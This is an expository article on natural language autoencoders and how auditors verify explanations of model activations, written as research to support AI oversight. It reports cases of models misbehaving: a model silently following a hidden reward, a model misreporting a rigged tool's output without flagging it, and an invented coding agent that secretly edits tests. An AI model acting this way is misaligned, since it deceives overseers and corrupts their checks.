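# Checking explanations of a language model's activations: claims about the prompt and claims about the model's reasoning

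## Tools that describe activations in words, and the problem they leave an auditor

A large language model turns words into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and uses the result to predict the next word. Since 2024, researchers have built tools that take one list from the middle of this process, called an activation, and describe it in English. Auditors, who check whether a model behaves deceptively or dangerously, read these descriptions as evidence of what the model was doing when it gave an answer. A single description usually mixes claims about the text the model had received with claims about what the model was inferring or planning. These tools are difficult to use mainly because the transcript is enough to check claims about the text but not claims about the model's reasoning.

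### Activations, and why an auditor wants to read them

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a second module transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector that arrived from the layer below. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the result as a running sum:

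vector at layer ℓ = embedding + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

An activation is the value of this sum at one layer and one token position while the model processes a particular text. A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers yields 60,000 activations, each a list of several thousand numbers. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activation at the tenth token can carry information about the first ten tokens but not about later ones. In the early layers the vector mostly represents the word itself, and in the late layers it mostly represents the model's prediction of the next word. An auditor who wants to study the processing between these two stages usually looks at a layer somewhere in the middle.

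Auditors look at a model's activations because the model may act on something it never writes down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy case with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. A user asks for a random odd integer. The system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation, contains a line of code that assigns a reward to even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. The researchers could tell that the reward line was driving the answer because they could remove it and run the model again. An auditor with one long transcript from real use often doesn't know which line to remove and can't tell from what the model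 wrote.

### From patching to question answering

Older tools for reading activations produce output that is much less expressive than a sentence. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property chosen in advance, such as whether a text has a positive tone. The logit lens converts an activation into a ranking of likely next tokens.

In January 2024, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues at Google Research and Tel Aviv University proposed in *Patchscopes* that a language model could translate its own activations into words. They run the model on a text and copy the activation at one token. They then run it again on an unrelated prompt, replace the activation at a chosen position with the copy, and let the model continue. The second prompt determines what kind of information comes out. One such prompt is a row of repetitions (cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?) with the copied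 activation at the question mark, so that a model continuing the pattern names whatever the activation represents. The group also used a prompt that elicits descriptions to decode the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The output pointed first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and then to Alexander.

The second run has no access to the original text, so any information it has about that text must have come through the one vector. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers above the patch can add information that wasn't in the vector. This caveat also applies to the later tools.

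Chen, Vondrick and Mao arrived at nearly the same method in *SelfIE* (March 2024). Their prompt asks the model to repeat or summarise a message made of placeholder tokens, whose vectors they replace with the activation. They also met an early form of a problem that recurs in later work. A model tends to finish a sentence it has begun, even if the activation doesn't supply the rest. Given an activation that stands for Mount Everest, it might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, when only the name came from the activation. They therefore scored each word of the output by how much the activation raised its probability.

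Neither method involves any training. Barez and colleagues consider this a weakness because an ordinary language model has never received a similar vector in that place, and may garble or lose part of the content. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced later in 2024, fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and the correct answer. In an example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, the activation comes from an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the next reply. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer is that they briefly convey self-assured victory. A verbalizer is a model that takes an activation as input and writes English about it, whether by prompting or by training. The target model is the model that supplied the activation.

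In December 2025 came a more general version. An activation oracle, as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use the term, is a verbalizer trained on a wide enough mixture of tasks that a researcher can put any question to it. Its prompt names the layer the activations came from, then has one placeholder token per activation, then the question. At the first layer of the oracle, the method adds each activation v to the vector h already present at its placeholder, after rescaling v to the same length:

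h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set has about a million examples of three types: LatentQA's questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and tasks in which the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the activation's position. Karvonen and colleagues then applied the trained oracles to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. The oracles could sometimes state the secret even though it appeared nowhere in the prompt.

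In all three types of training example, the right answer comes from a text. Nobody has labels for what a target model is really computing, so the researchers could not train the oracle on them. The oracle must therefore generalise from texts to computations, and it may not do so reliably. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often guesses wrong and, because it was not trained to express uncertainty, answers even when its confidence is low. A shorter account of the work, published by Anthropic, describes a subtler failure. A target model may have registered several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice at guessing demographics could combine them itself and report "Irish", and the auditor would mistake the oracle's inference for the target's.

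### The natural language autoencoder

An oracle can also produce a plausible reply from the question alone, for example when an auditor asks whether the target model took the user for a Russian speaker. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, needs neither questions nor labelled answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits both them and Chalnev, who independently reached a closely related design, with the idea.

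An autoencoder is a network that learns to encode its input in a restricted code and reconstruct the input from that code. In an NLA, the input is an activation and the code is a few short passages of English. In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it".

1. The target model reads the line. The researchers save its activation at the line break, from a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and rescale it to length 1. This vector is h.
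2. The verbalizer, a model with the same architecture as the target, receives a fixed prompt that tells it to describe a vector. One special token in the prompt marks the place for the vector. Where the model would normally use that token's embedding, the researchers insert h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then generates text in the usual way, one token at a time, and the result is the explanation, four or five snippets long. It never sees the line about the carrot.
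3. The reconstructor has the same architecture too, but stops at the layer from which h came. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the final token into a vector r, its estimate of h. The reconstructor sees neither h nor the original line.

Training aims to make r land close to h. With E standing for the average over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer might write for them, the quantity to minimise is the squared distance:

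L = E ‖h − r‖²

The two halves are trained on this error in different ways. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. Its input is the explanation, the correct output is h, and each step adjusts the weights to move r towards h. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, and the error cannot be propagated back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, explanations that lead to smaller errors get higher rewards, and the update makes those explanations more likely.

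L does not require an explanation to be readable English or to be related in meaning to the activation. A private code would work just as well if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start, in which both halves are first trained on summaries of text written by another Claude model, and with a penalty on the verbalizer for drifting far from the style it learned there. Explanations are fluent because of these two measures, so their fluency is not evidence that their contents are right.

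### What the reconstruction score measures

A raw squared distance means little by itself, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with the error of a lazy alternative that ignores the explanation and always returns the mean activation m:

FVE = 1 − E ‖h − r‖² / E ‖h − m‖²

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the test set contained only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5). Guessing the mean gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for each activation, so the denominator of the FVE fraction is 0.5. Suppose the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first activation, a squared error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, a squared error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. The average error is 0.14, so the FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. A score of 1 would mean exact recovery, 0 would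 mean no improvement on guessing the mean, and a negative score would mean the NLA did worse than guessing the mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reach an FVE of around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Openly released NLAs fall in the same range. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, by kitft, gives an FVE of 0.752 for layer 20 of a small Qwen model, measured on the kind of text the NLA was trained on. For a larger, newer Qwen model, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports that FVE rose from 53% to about 78% over 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

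These figures are not very good for comparing tools, because the denominator depends on how widely the test activations are spread. If the lazy guess in the example above had been off by only 0.2 on average, the same reconstruction error of 0.14 would have given an FVE of 0.30. Among the Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two for Haiku throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests of whether explanations contained information the researchers expected to find. Each NLA also covers only one layer, so its explanations can miss information in other layers.

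More important for an auditor, no step in the calculation compares the explanation with the facts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it. A sentence can pick out one activation, and so allow an excellent reconstruction, while being wrong about what that activation does in the model. An FVE of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of the statements in the explanations are true, or even that any particular one is. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* recounts an early result of this sort from Chalnev, whose system produced explanations that picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev read this mostly as a sign that the round trip was working, not that the descriptions were good.

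The pressure to reconstruct activations seems to favour explanations that contain real information, though it does not guarantee that any one claim is true. On all three Claude models, the explanations became more informative on the five tests as the FVE rose, though some of the gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a text-classification test.

### Claims the transcript cannot settle

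The explanation for the carrot line mixes different kinds of statement. It fairly describes a humorous verse about an animal, but it also quotes a phrase about "wearing my white jacket" that doesn't appear in the prompt. It also predicts that the verse will turn out to be about a rabbit, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took as a sign that Opus 4.6 was already planning its rhyme. A reader can quickly find the white jacket error by checking the prompt, but can't check for a plan that way, because any plan would have existed only in the model.

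In another of their cases, which has higher stakes, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had then gone back to that stored answer. The transcript fits this account, but it fits equally well with the model recalculating the answer after seeing the tool's output. An auditor deciding whether the model misreports its tools needs to know which happened.

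A confabulation is a fluent claim that is false or has no basis in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs confabulate at a substantial rate. They studied these errors by having another model extract checkable claims from each explanation and judge them against the original text. This method needs a text to judge against, and they caution that their results hold "only for claims about the input text, not for claims about model cognition". An auditor who reads that the model suspected a trap, or had settled on an answer in advance, therefore has no measured error rate for such claims. The rate could be lower than for claims about the prompt, or much higher.

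Anthropic also acknowledges in its plain-language announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that invented details about the text are easy to catch, but that the same fault could extend to statements about internal reasoning, which are harder to verify. A verbalizer may also write something true about the model's reasoning simply because the reasoning was easy to guess from the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) reserve "privileged" for information that a person can get only by inspecting the model's internal states, and they doubt the value of a verbalizer that only passes on information from the input, which an auditor already has.

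### Who relies on these explanations

For now, the computing power the method requires limits its use more than these doubts do. Training the NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors for the reinforcement learning alone. An NLA generates roughly 500 tokens of explanation for each activation, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and auditors have to choose which positions to read.

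Outsiders can use natural language autoencoders (NLAs) without training their own. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone read explanations for a Gemma and a Llama model in a browser. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an existing NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model without retraining, with a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only for the largest model they tried. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote of turning Claude's thoughts into text, and news coverage repeated the phrase. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes it literally may treat an explanation as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating one as evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

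The most important user of NLA explanations so far is Anthropic itself, which read them when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release.

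## Sorting the claims in an explanation

A single sentence from a natural language autoencoder often makes several kinds of claim, probably because of the warm start. For that stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features of a text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They asked it to track both the words to expect and the patterns in the text that lead to that expectation. Verbalizers trained on these lists keep their style. An auditor therefore has to split an explanation into single claims and work out what evidence would settle each one before checking it.

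### Splitting an explanation into single claims

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) includes an explanation of an activation from an announcement by a Korean language programme, apparently at Cornell. The explanation's first phrase describes a student organisation at UC Berkeley that promotes a Korean language club at Loyola Chicago. A reader can only call the phrase as a whole half right, but can split it into four claims. The claims about the topic and the university setting are correct, and the two about which university it is are wrong.

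An auditor splitting an explanation into claims can adopt three rules from the splitting prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for checking what models write about images. Each claim must state exactly one fact, name its subject instead of using a pronoun, and add no inference of the splitter's own.

Two other rules in that prompt would harm an audit. One turns hedged claims into assertions by deleting words such as "possibly". An explanation that reads "the model may suspect a trap" is weaker evidence than one that reads "the model suspects a trap". The other drops interpretive claims that can't be verified from the image. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, similarly told their judge, a Claude model, to skip any claim in an activation explanation whose truth it could not determine. That was reasonable for measuring accuracy about the text, but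 in an audit it would discard most claims about the model's reasoning, which are usually the reason for using the tool. The auditor should keep these claims on the list, hedges included, and mark them as unsettled.

### Four classes of claim

Claims about the input are about the text the target model had received. A reader can settle them by reading the transcript up to the activation's token, since later tokens can't affect the activation. If a user first complains in the tenth message, any mention of the complaint in an explanation of an activation from the fourth message is at best a lucky prediction.

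Expectation claims are about the text the target model is about to produce. The rest of the transcript is a weak check on these claims, because it records only one of the continuations the model might have written. Running the model several times from the same token better shows what it was likely to write. Bazzani and Mossing use four continuations of at most 40 tokens each, which is rather few. If the model produces some continuation a quarter of the time, four samples will all miss it in about a third of cases (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Forty tokens are also too short to test a claim about how an agent will finish a long task.

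A third kind of claim is about what the activation encodes, for example that it represents the user as a beginner. The transcript isn't enough to check such a claim, so researchers have to measure the activation, for instance with a probe, or change it and observe the effect.

The fourth class consists of claims about the process or motive behind an action, such as the claim that a model ignored a tool's output because it had already worked out the answer. Even a perfect reading of the activation may not be enough to confirm such a claim, because an activation can contain information that has no effect on what the model does next. The natural test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes too.

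Two very similar experiments show how easily claims about the input and claims about causes get confused. In both, researchers showed a model about thirty multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations correctly reported if the marks pointed to the right answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations revealed if a misleading mark had caused a wrong answer. To determine whether it had, they had to remove the mark and rerun the model.

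When Bazzani and Mossing measure accuracy, they sort claims into only three groups: claims about the text, claims about expected continuations, and uncheckable claims. They divide claims similarly when they train a verbalizer to be more factual. A judge model reads the text, the four continuations and a batch of explanations, then scores each explanation from 1 to 9, and the score feeds into the verbalizer's reward. Accurate claims about the text or its continuation raise the score, and wrong ones lower it. Under the judge's instructions, claims about subtext, the author's intent or the model's inner state don't affect the score. But the instructions also reserve the lowest score for explanations that are mostly invented, wrong or uncheckable, so a verbalizer that wrote only about inner states would score badly.

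A judge that sees only text can put all the claims it can't check in one group, but an auditor has other tools and needs finer divisions. A probe may help check a claim about what the activation encodes without establishing the motive, and no test on the model can establish what a human author intended. The reward also does not train the verbalizer to get individual claims about the model's reasoning right, so those claims may not become more accurate even if claims about the text do.

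### What a transcript and an activation can each settle

Kevin Denamganaï puts these distinctions into symbols in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Let π stand for one forward pass of the target model, meaning its weights, the input conversation and the computation that produced the activation h. An account is a statement offered as a description of what happened. Denamganaï defines three sets of accounts:

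- A_proc(π) contains every account that is true of the forward pass as a whole, including accounts of what the model plans or intends.
- A_input(π) contains those that the transcript settles by itself, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance".
- A_h(h) contains those that the activation settles.

"Settles" has an exact meaning here. Take every forward pass π′ that would have produced the same activation h. The activation settles an account only if the account is true of all of them:

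A_h(h) = ⋂ { A_proc(π′) : π′ produces h }

Suppose two conversations about a refund differ only in the user's name, James in one and John in the other, and both produce the same activation at the final token. "The user's name is James" is true of only one conversation, so we can check it against the transcript but can't determine it from the activation alone. "The user wants a refund" is true of both. If it is also true of every other input that produces this activation, the activation alone is enough to establish it.

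The definition extends to any evidence X that a monitor might read, whether that is a transcript, an activation or both:

A_X(x) = ⋂ { A_proc(π′) : X(π′) = x }

Extra evidence can only rule out passes, so an account that was true of every pass before is still true of every pass that remains. A monitor who reads both the transcript and the activation can therefore settle everything that a monitor with only the transcript can, and perhaps more. The activation can help only with accounts that are in A_X but not in A_input. For example, the transcript already shows whether the user asked about trademarks, so no tool can answer that question better than careful reading.

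A monitor who reads only the activation h has no such guarantee. The activation may not encode every detail of the prompt, so this monitor can do worse than someone with the transcript. Explanations are limited in the same way because a verbalizer generates them from h alone. Even a detailed explanation cannot settle a question that h does not contain enough information to answer.

Denamganaï considers accounts in A_h but outside A_input the most important for oversight. One example is the secrets that Karvonen and colleagues recovered from fine-tuned models, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Denamganaï's experiment tested whether explanations favour a true account over a slightly altered one, but it used only accounts whose truth can be determined from the transcript. A motive may lie outside both sets. Attention modules can bring in information from other tokens at later layers, so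 a model may act on information that never passed through the activation the auditor is reading.

The contents of these sets depend on which alternative passes we allow. If the weights are fixed, the transcript determines the whole computation and would in principle settle everything. If the weights can be anything at all, some other network could produce the same numbers through a quite different computation, so h would settle almost nothing. The definitions are most useful when π′ ranges over the models that an auditor cannot yet rule out, such as an ordinary model and one with a trained-in secret. But they don't provide a way to find out whether a particular account is true of an activation. Denamganaï connects this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer from outside.

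### An invented explanation, sorted

Suppose a user writes to a coding agent: "Third time I'm asking. The date parser is still broken. Fix it without changing the tests." The agent runs the tests, and the run ends with exit code 1. An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops, with 0 for success and other values for failure. An auditor then reads the activation at the last token before the agent's next command. The explanation below is invented, like the rest of this example:

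> An angry user asked for a fix that doesn't change the tests. A file edit comes next. The model thinks the exit code is what gets graded, and it intends to hide the change.

| Claim | Class | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a fix without changing tests | Input | The user's message |
| The user is angry | Input or activation, depending on the reading | The wording of the message, or a measurement of the activation |
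| A file edit comes next | Expected continuation | Repeated runs from the same token |
| The model takes the exit code to be what is graded | What the activation encodes | A measurement of the activation, or an experiment that changes it |
| The model means to hide the change | Process or motive | An experiment that changes the supposed reason for the action |

The claim about the file edit is easy to test, but it doesn't specify a file. The user wanted an edit to the parser, and an edit to the tests would break the instruction. "The change" in the last claim is just as vague. Someone splitting the explanation into standalone claims might expand it to "the change to the tests", and so add the most damaging detail on the list themselves. It is safer to keep the original wording and use the sampled continuations to see which file the agent edits.

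The claim about the exit code attributes a view to the model. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives a rule for such cases: treat "X predicts Y" as a fact about X, even if Y is speculative. So it doesn't matter here whether anyone grades the exit code. The model may have imagined a grader, or it may have disregarded a real one that the prompt describes.

The word "takes" may also be stronger than the evidence justifies. In the toy case where the system prompt rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers, experiments linked an internal state to the model's choice of number. Šekrst and Geld think that state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the task instructions or just a disposition towards a certain output.

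A claim that the model means to hide something requires the most care. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes two cases that show why. In the first, a user asked for software to disguise safety tests so that a model could not tell it was being evaluated. Opus 4.6 refused, but its reasons made little sense in context, and the investigators wondered whether they were a cover story. Components of its activations associated with deception were active. However, they had already become active while Opus 4.6 was reading the request, so Anthropic interpreted them as the model's view of the task rather than its own intent to deceive.

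In the second case, the rigged code tool returned 492, but the model answered 491. An explanation of the activation on the next token contained the sentence "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." A separate analysis of the computation traced the answer to a calculation the model had made before calling the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised its report as misleading only after writing it. The activation may have encoded deception, as the explanation said, but a desire to deceive does not seem to have produced the answer. An auditor of the coding agent would likewise need to know who is hiding something from whom, and whether the idea of hiding it arose before or after the edit.

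### Claims with more than one reading

"The user is angry" can be a claim that the message expresses anger. "Third time I'm asking" supports that claim, though some readers would call it impatience. It can also be a claim that the model represents the user as angry. Models seem able to do this, since *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One claim can be true while the other is false, because a model may fail to represent anger that a message expresses, or represent the user as angry when the message expresses no anger. An auditor should write down and check the two claims separately.

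The claim about the tests can also be read as a claim about what the activation encodes. The user gave the instruction, but the activation may not encode it when the agent starts to edit. This matters in an audit because an agent that has lost track of an instruction has a different fault from one that is ignoring it.

An activation may lack some of the information in the prompt. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes training a model so that a simple linear classifier could recover certain content of its context from an activation. The classifier scored about 0.8 on this model and 0.03, no better than chance, on a matched model without the training. A linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the low score doesn't prove that the content was absent. But it does show that content in the prompt couldn't necessarily be read from that activation.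 A verbalizer might still mention such content correctly by guessing, since instructions to leave the tests alone, for example, are common in coding tasks.

A statement can also be false of the prompt and true of the model. Early training snapshots of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish or another language. One such prompt came from a distressed person who was awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. According to the system card, the explanation at the word "next" included the statement "the text opens with Russian". The explanation at "sitting" described a message in broken English, probably translated from Russian. Both words come before "vodka", the first obvious hint of Russia. The statement at "next" is wrong about the prompt, and a judge with the transcript would count it as a confabulation.

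Other evidence suggested that the model did represent the user as Russian. Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components associated with concepts, and its component for Russia also became active at "next". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also searched the explanations for names of languages in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the reply appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

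These references were persistent and often came before any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. Some examples might have had prompts translated into English but responses mistakenly left in the original language, which could have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight hints. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

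Each finding supports a different part of the explanation. The component for Russia is evidence about what the activation encoded. The champagne test shows only that the reply did not depend on the word "vodka". The training data suggest why the model would look for a hidden native language, and they are fairly strong evidence because the researchers had described the fault before they found it in the data. The five transcripts are weaker evidence because the model switched language in all of them, so they can't show how often explanations name a foreign language when the model then answers in English.

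A statement that is false of the prompt may still be true of the model, and in the Russian case there was evidence for this. Zhang and Turner call claims "plausible" or "implausible" instead of true or false partly because they cannot rule this possibility out. But the possibility alone is not evidence for any particular claim. The auditor should record "the text opens with Russian" as false of the input, and enter "the model represents the text as Russian" as a separate claim that needs its own support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no comparable support for the white jacket in the explanation of the carrot couplet, so it should stay on the list as a false claim about the prompt.

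## Checking what an explanation says about the prompt

A single false detail, like the white jacket in the explanation of the carrot couplet, is weak evidence about the tool that produced it. To learn how often a verbalizer is wrong about the prompt, an auditor has to grade many claims from many explanations. Researchers usually have another language model do the grading. The error rates they find are high, but hard to compare because each group counts errors differently.

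### Grading the claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on text resembling a model's pretraining data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, extracted the verifiable claims from each explanation, then judged whether each claim was valid and how specific it was.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use stricter rules. Their judge reads the explanation next to the text the target model had received, splits the explanation into single claims and gives each claim one of four verdicts:

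- supported, if the text states or implies it
- contradicted, if the text is incompatible with it
- unsupported, if the text does neither
- not assessed, if it is about upcoming text or hidden computation

The judge must quote the passage behind every "supported" or "contradicted" verdict, so an auditor can confirm with a text search that the passage exists. "Unsupported" verdicts have no quotation, so they are the most worth checking by hand.

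Lek and colleagues call their error rate assertion risk:

assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported)

Suppose the judge finds four supported claims, one contradicted claim and three unsupported claims, and leaves two unassessed. The assertion risk is 4/8, or 50%. An auditor who counted only contradictions as errors and dropped the unsupported claims would get 1/5, or 20%, so an error rate is hard to interpret without its counting rule.

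The judge needs testing too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Haiku 4.5 as generally reliable but sometimes wrong. One simple test is to give the judge cases with known answers. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï did this with a judge that decides whether two accounts mean the same thing. It labeled identical accounts the same 97.5% of the time and heavily altered accounts different 100% of the time. A judge that passes these easy cases could still miss a single changed word, so it is safer to also grade a sample of real claims by hand and compare those grades with the judge's.

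The hand-graded sample also lets the auditor correct the measured rate. If the judge flags a share d of the bad claims and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then:

true error rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

With d = 0.9, f = 0.2 and a measured rate of 55%, the true rate is 0.35/0.7, or 50%. The margin of error should depend on the number of texts rather than the number of claims, because claims from one explanation tend to be right or wrong together. The texts should also resemble those in the audit, because a rate measured on web articles may not hold for the long transcript of a coding agent.

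### Themes, details and repetition

One text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used was about Korean historical records. Some claims in its explanations described a theme, such as records of the Joseon dynasty. Others named an entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, or gave details, such as alleged quotations. Across their texts, claims about themes were right more often than claims about details.

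Even the false claims were usually related to the text. One explanation claimed that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The passage was about Korean historical records but did not mention them. An auditor should mark the claim false, but a reader who hadn't seen the passage could still learn from it roughly what the passage was about.

The activation itself may explain part of this pattern. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto trained linear probes on single activations from a small Qwen model. Corrected for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. Linear probes can miss information that is present. But if an activation contains the topic and no name, a verbalizer can only omit the name or guess, and a plausible guess may not worsen the reconstruction.

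Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether true claims recur. They explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers read explanations mainly for themes and give a specific claim more weight when it appears at several tokens.

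A claim that recurs in the explanations of several tokens may still be wrong about the prompt. In the transcript where Opus 4.6 switched to Russian, the explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian although the user had written in English. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, so whatever leads the verbalizer to a wrong statement at one token may well be present at the next. Repetition is therefore better evidence that a claim reflects something stable in the activations than that it is true of the prompt.

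### Error rates before and after training

Training an NLA for longer improves its reconstructions, but on the Claude models, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation.

Lek and colleagues found less reassuring results when they retrained NLAs with the published method on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The share of unsupported claims rose with the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", but these figures overstate the relationship because half of the index measures writing defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The change since the warm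 start is more useful. Late in training, assertion risk and the share of the explanation taken up by bad claims had risen by up to 11 percentage points.

The two groups used different target models, judges, texts, and models for writing the warm-start summaries. Any of these differences could explain why one rate stayed flat and the other rose. Neither group found that better reconstruction led to fewer false claims.

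Lek and colleagues also graded the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The NLAs' assertion risk ranged from 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B to 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates may be higher than an auditor would see on long documents, since at least some of the test texts were only a sentence long, which left little text for a claim to match. But the explanations were informative. From the explanation alone, a judge could pick the real continuation of a text out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. An explanation full of wrong names can still help the judge if the names suggest the right subject, as the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* does.

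### Using the reconstructor as a checker

An NLA comes with a component that might be able to check claims without a judge. If the reconstructor needs a claim in order to rebuild the activation, perhaps the claim reflects something in the activation. To test claim c, the auditor deletes it from the explanation z and measures how much the error grows. With h for the activation and r(z) for its reconstruction from z:

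Δ(c) = ‖h − r(z without c)‖² − ‖h − r(z)‖²

A large positive Δ means the reconstructor relied on the claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both differences were averages over many claims and were noisy on individual transcripts, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

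One weakness is that explanations repeat the same claims. The explanation of the carrot line mentions a rabbit in almost every passage, so deleting one mention would still leave the reconstructor with several others. A true claim can have a Δ near zero for this reason alone.

The reconstructor also responds mostly to the general subject. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA with a false alternative. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, reconstructions from the original explanations averaged 0.84. Only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing the whole explanation left the score at 0.75, but masking all its content words reduced it to 0.04. The 2% is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive, and in a related control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

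Such an experiment is reliable only if each edit changes a single claim and little else. Dingeto tried two models as editors. One changed exactly one claim in 68.4% of cases, and the other did so in 99.3%. The first often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made the reconstructor appear to rely on about seven times as many claims as it really did.

A false claim can also have a high Δ. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so that every fact was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing the correct name lowered the reconstruction score by 0.01, while changing "market" lowered it by 0.10 and changing "mirror" by 0.11. Training had apparently produced a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor, in which the wrong words carried useful information. Such codes appeared in all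 five runs with standard training. A second reconstructor, trained without the first pair's explanations, made little use of the coded words but still relied on the true claims. An auditor with the resources to train a second reconstructor would have a better check.

Released NLAs may not have this fault. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations from a Qwen NLA, the typical rewrite made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But a reconstructor can learn to reconstruct activations from false statements, even when they are in plain English. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on entirely implausible statements. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

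### The lineup test

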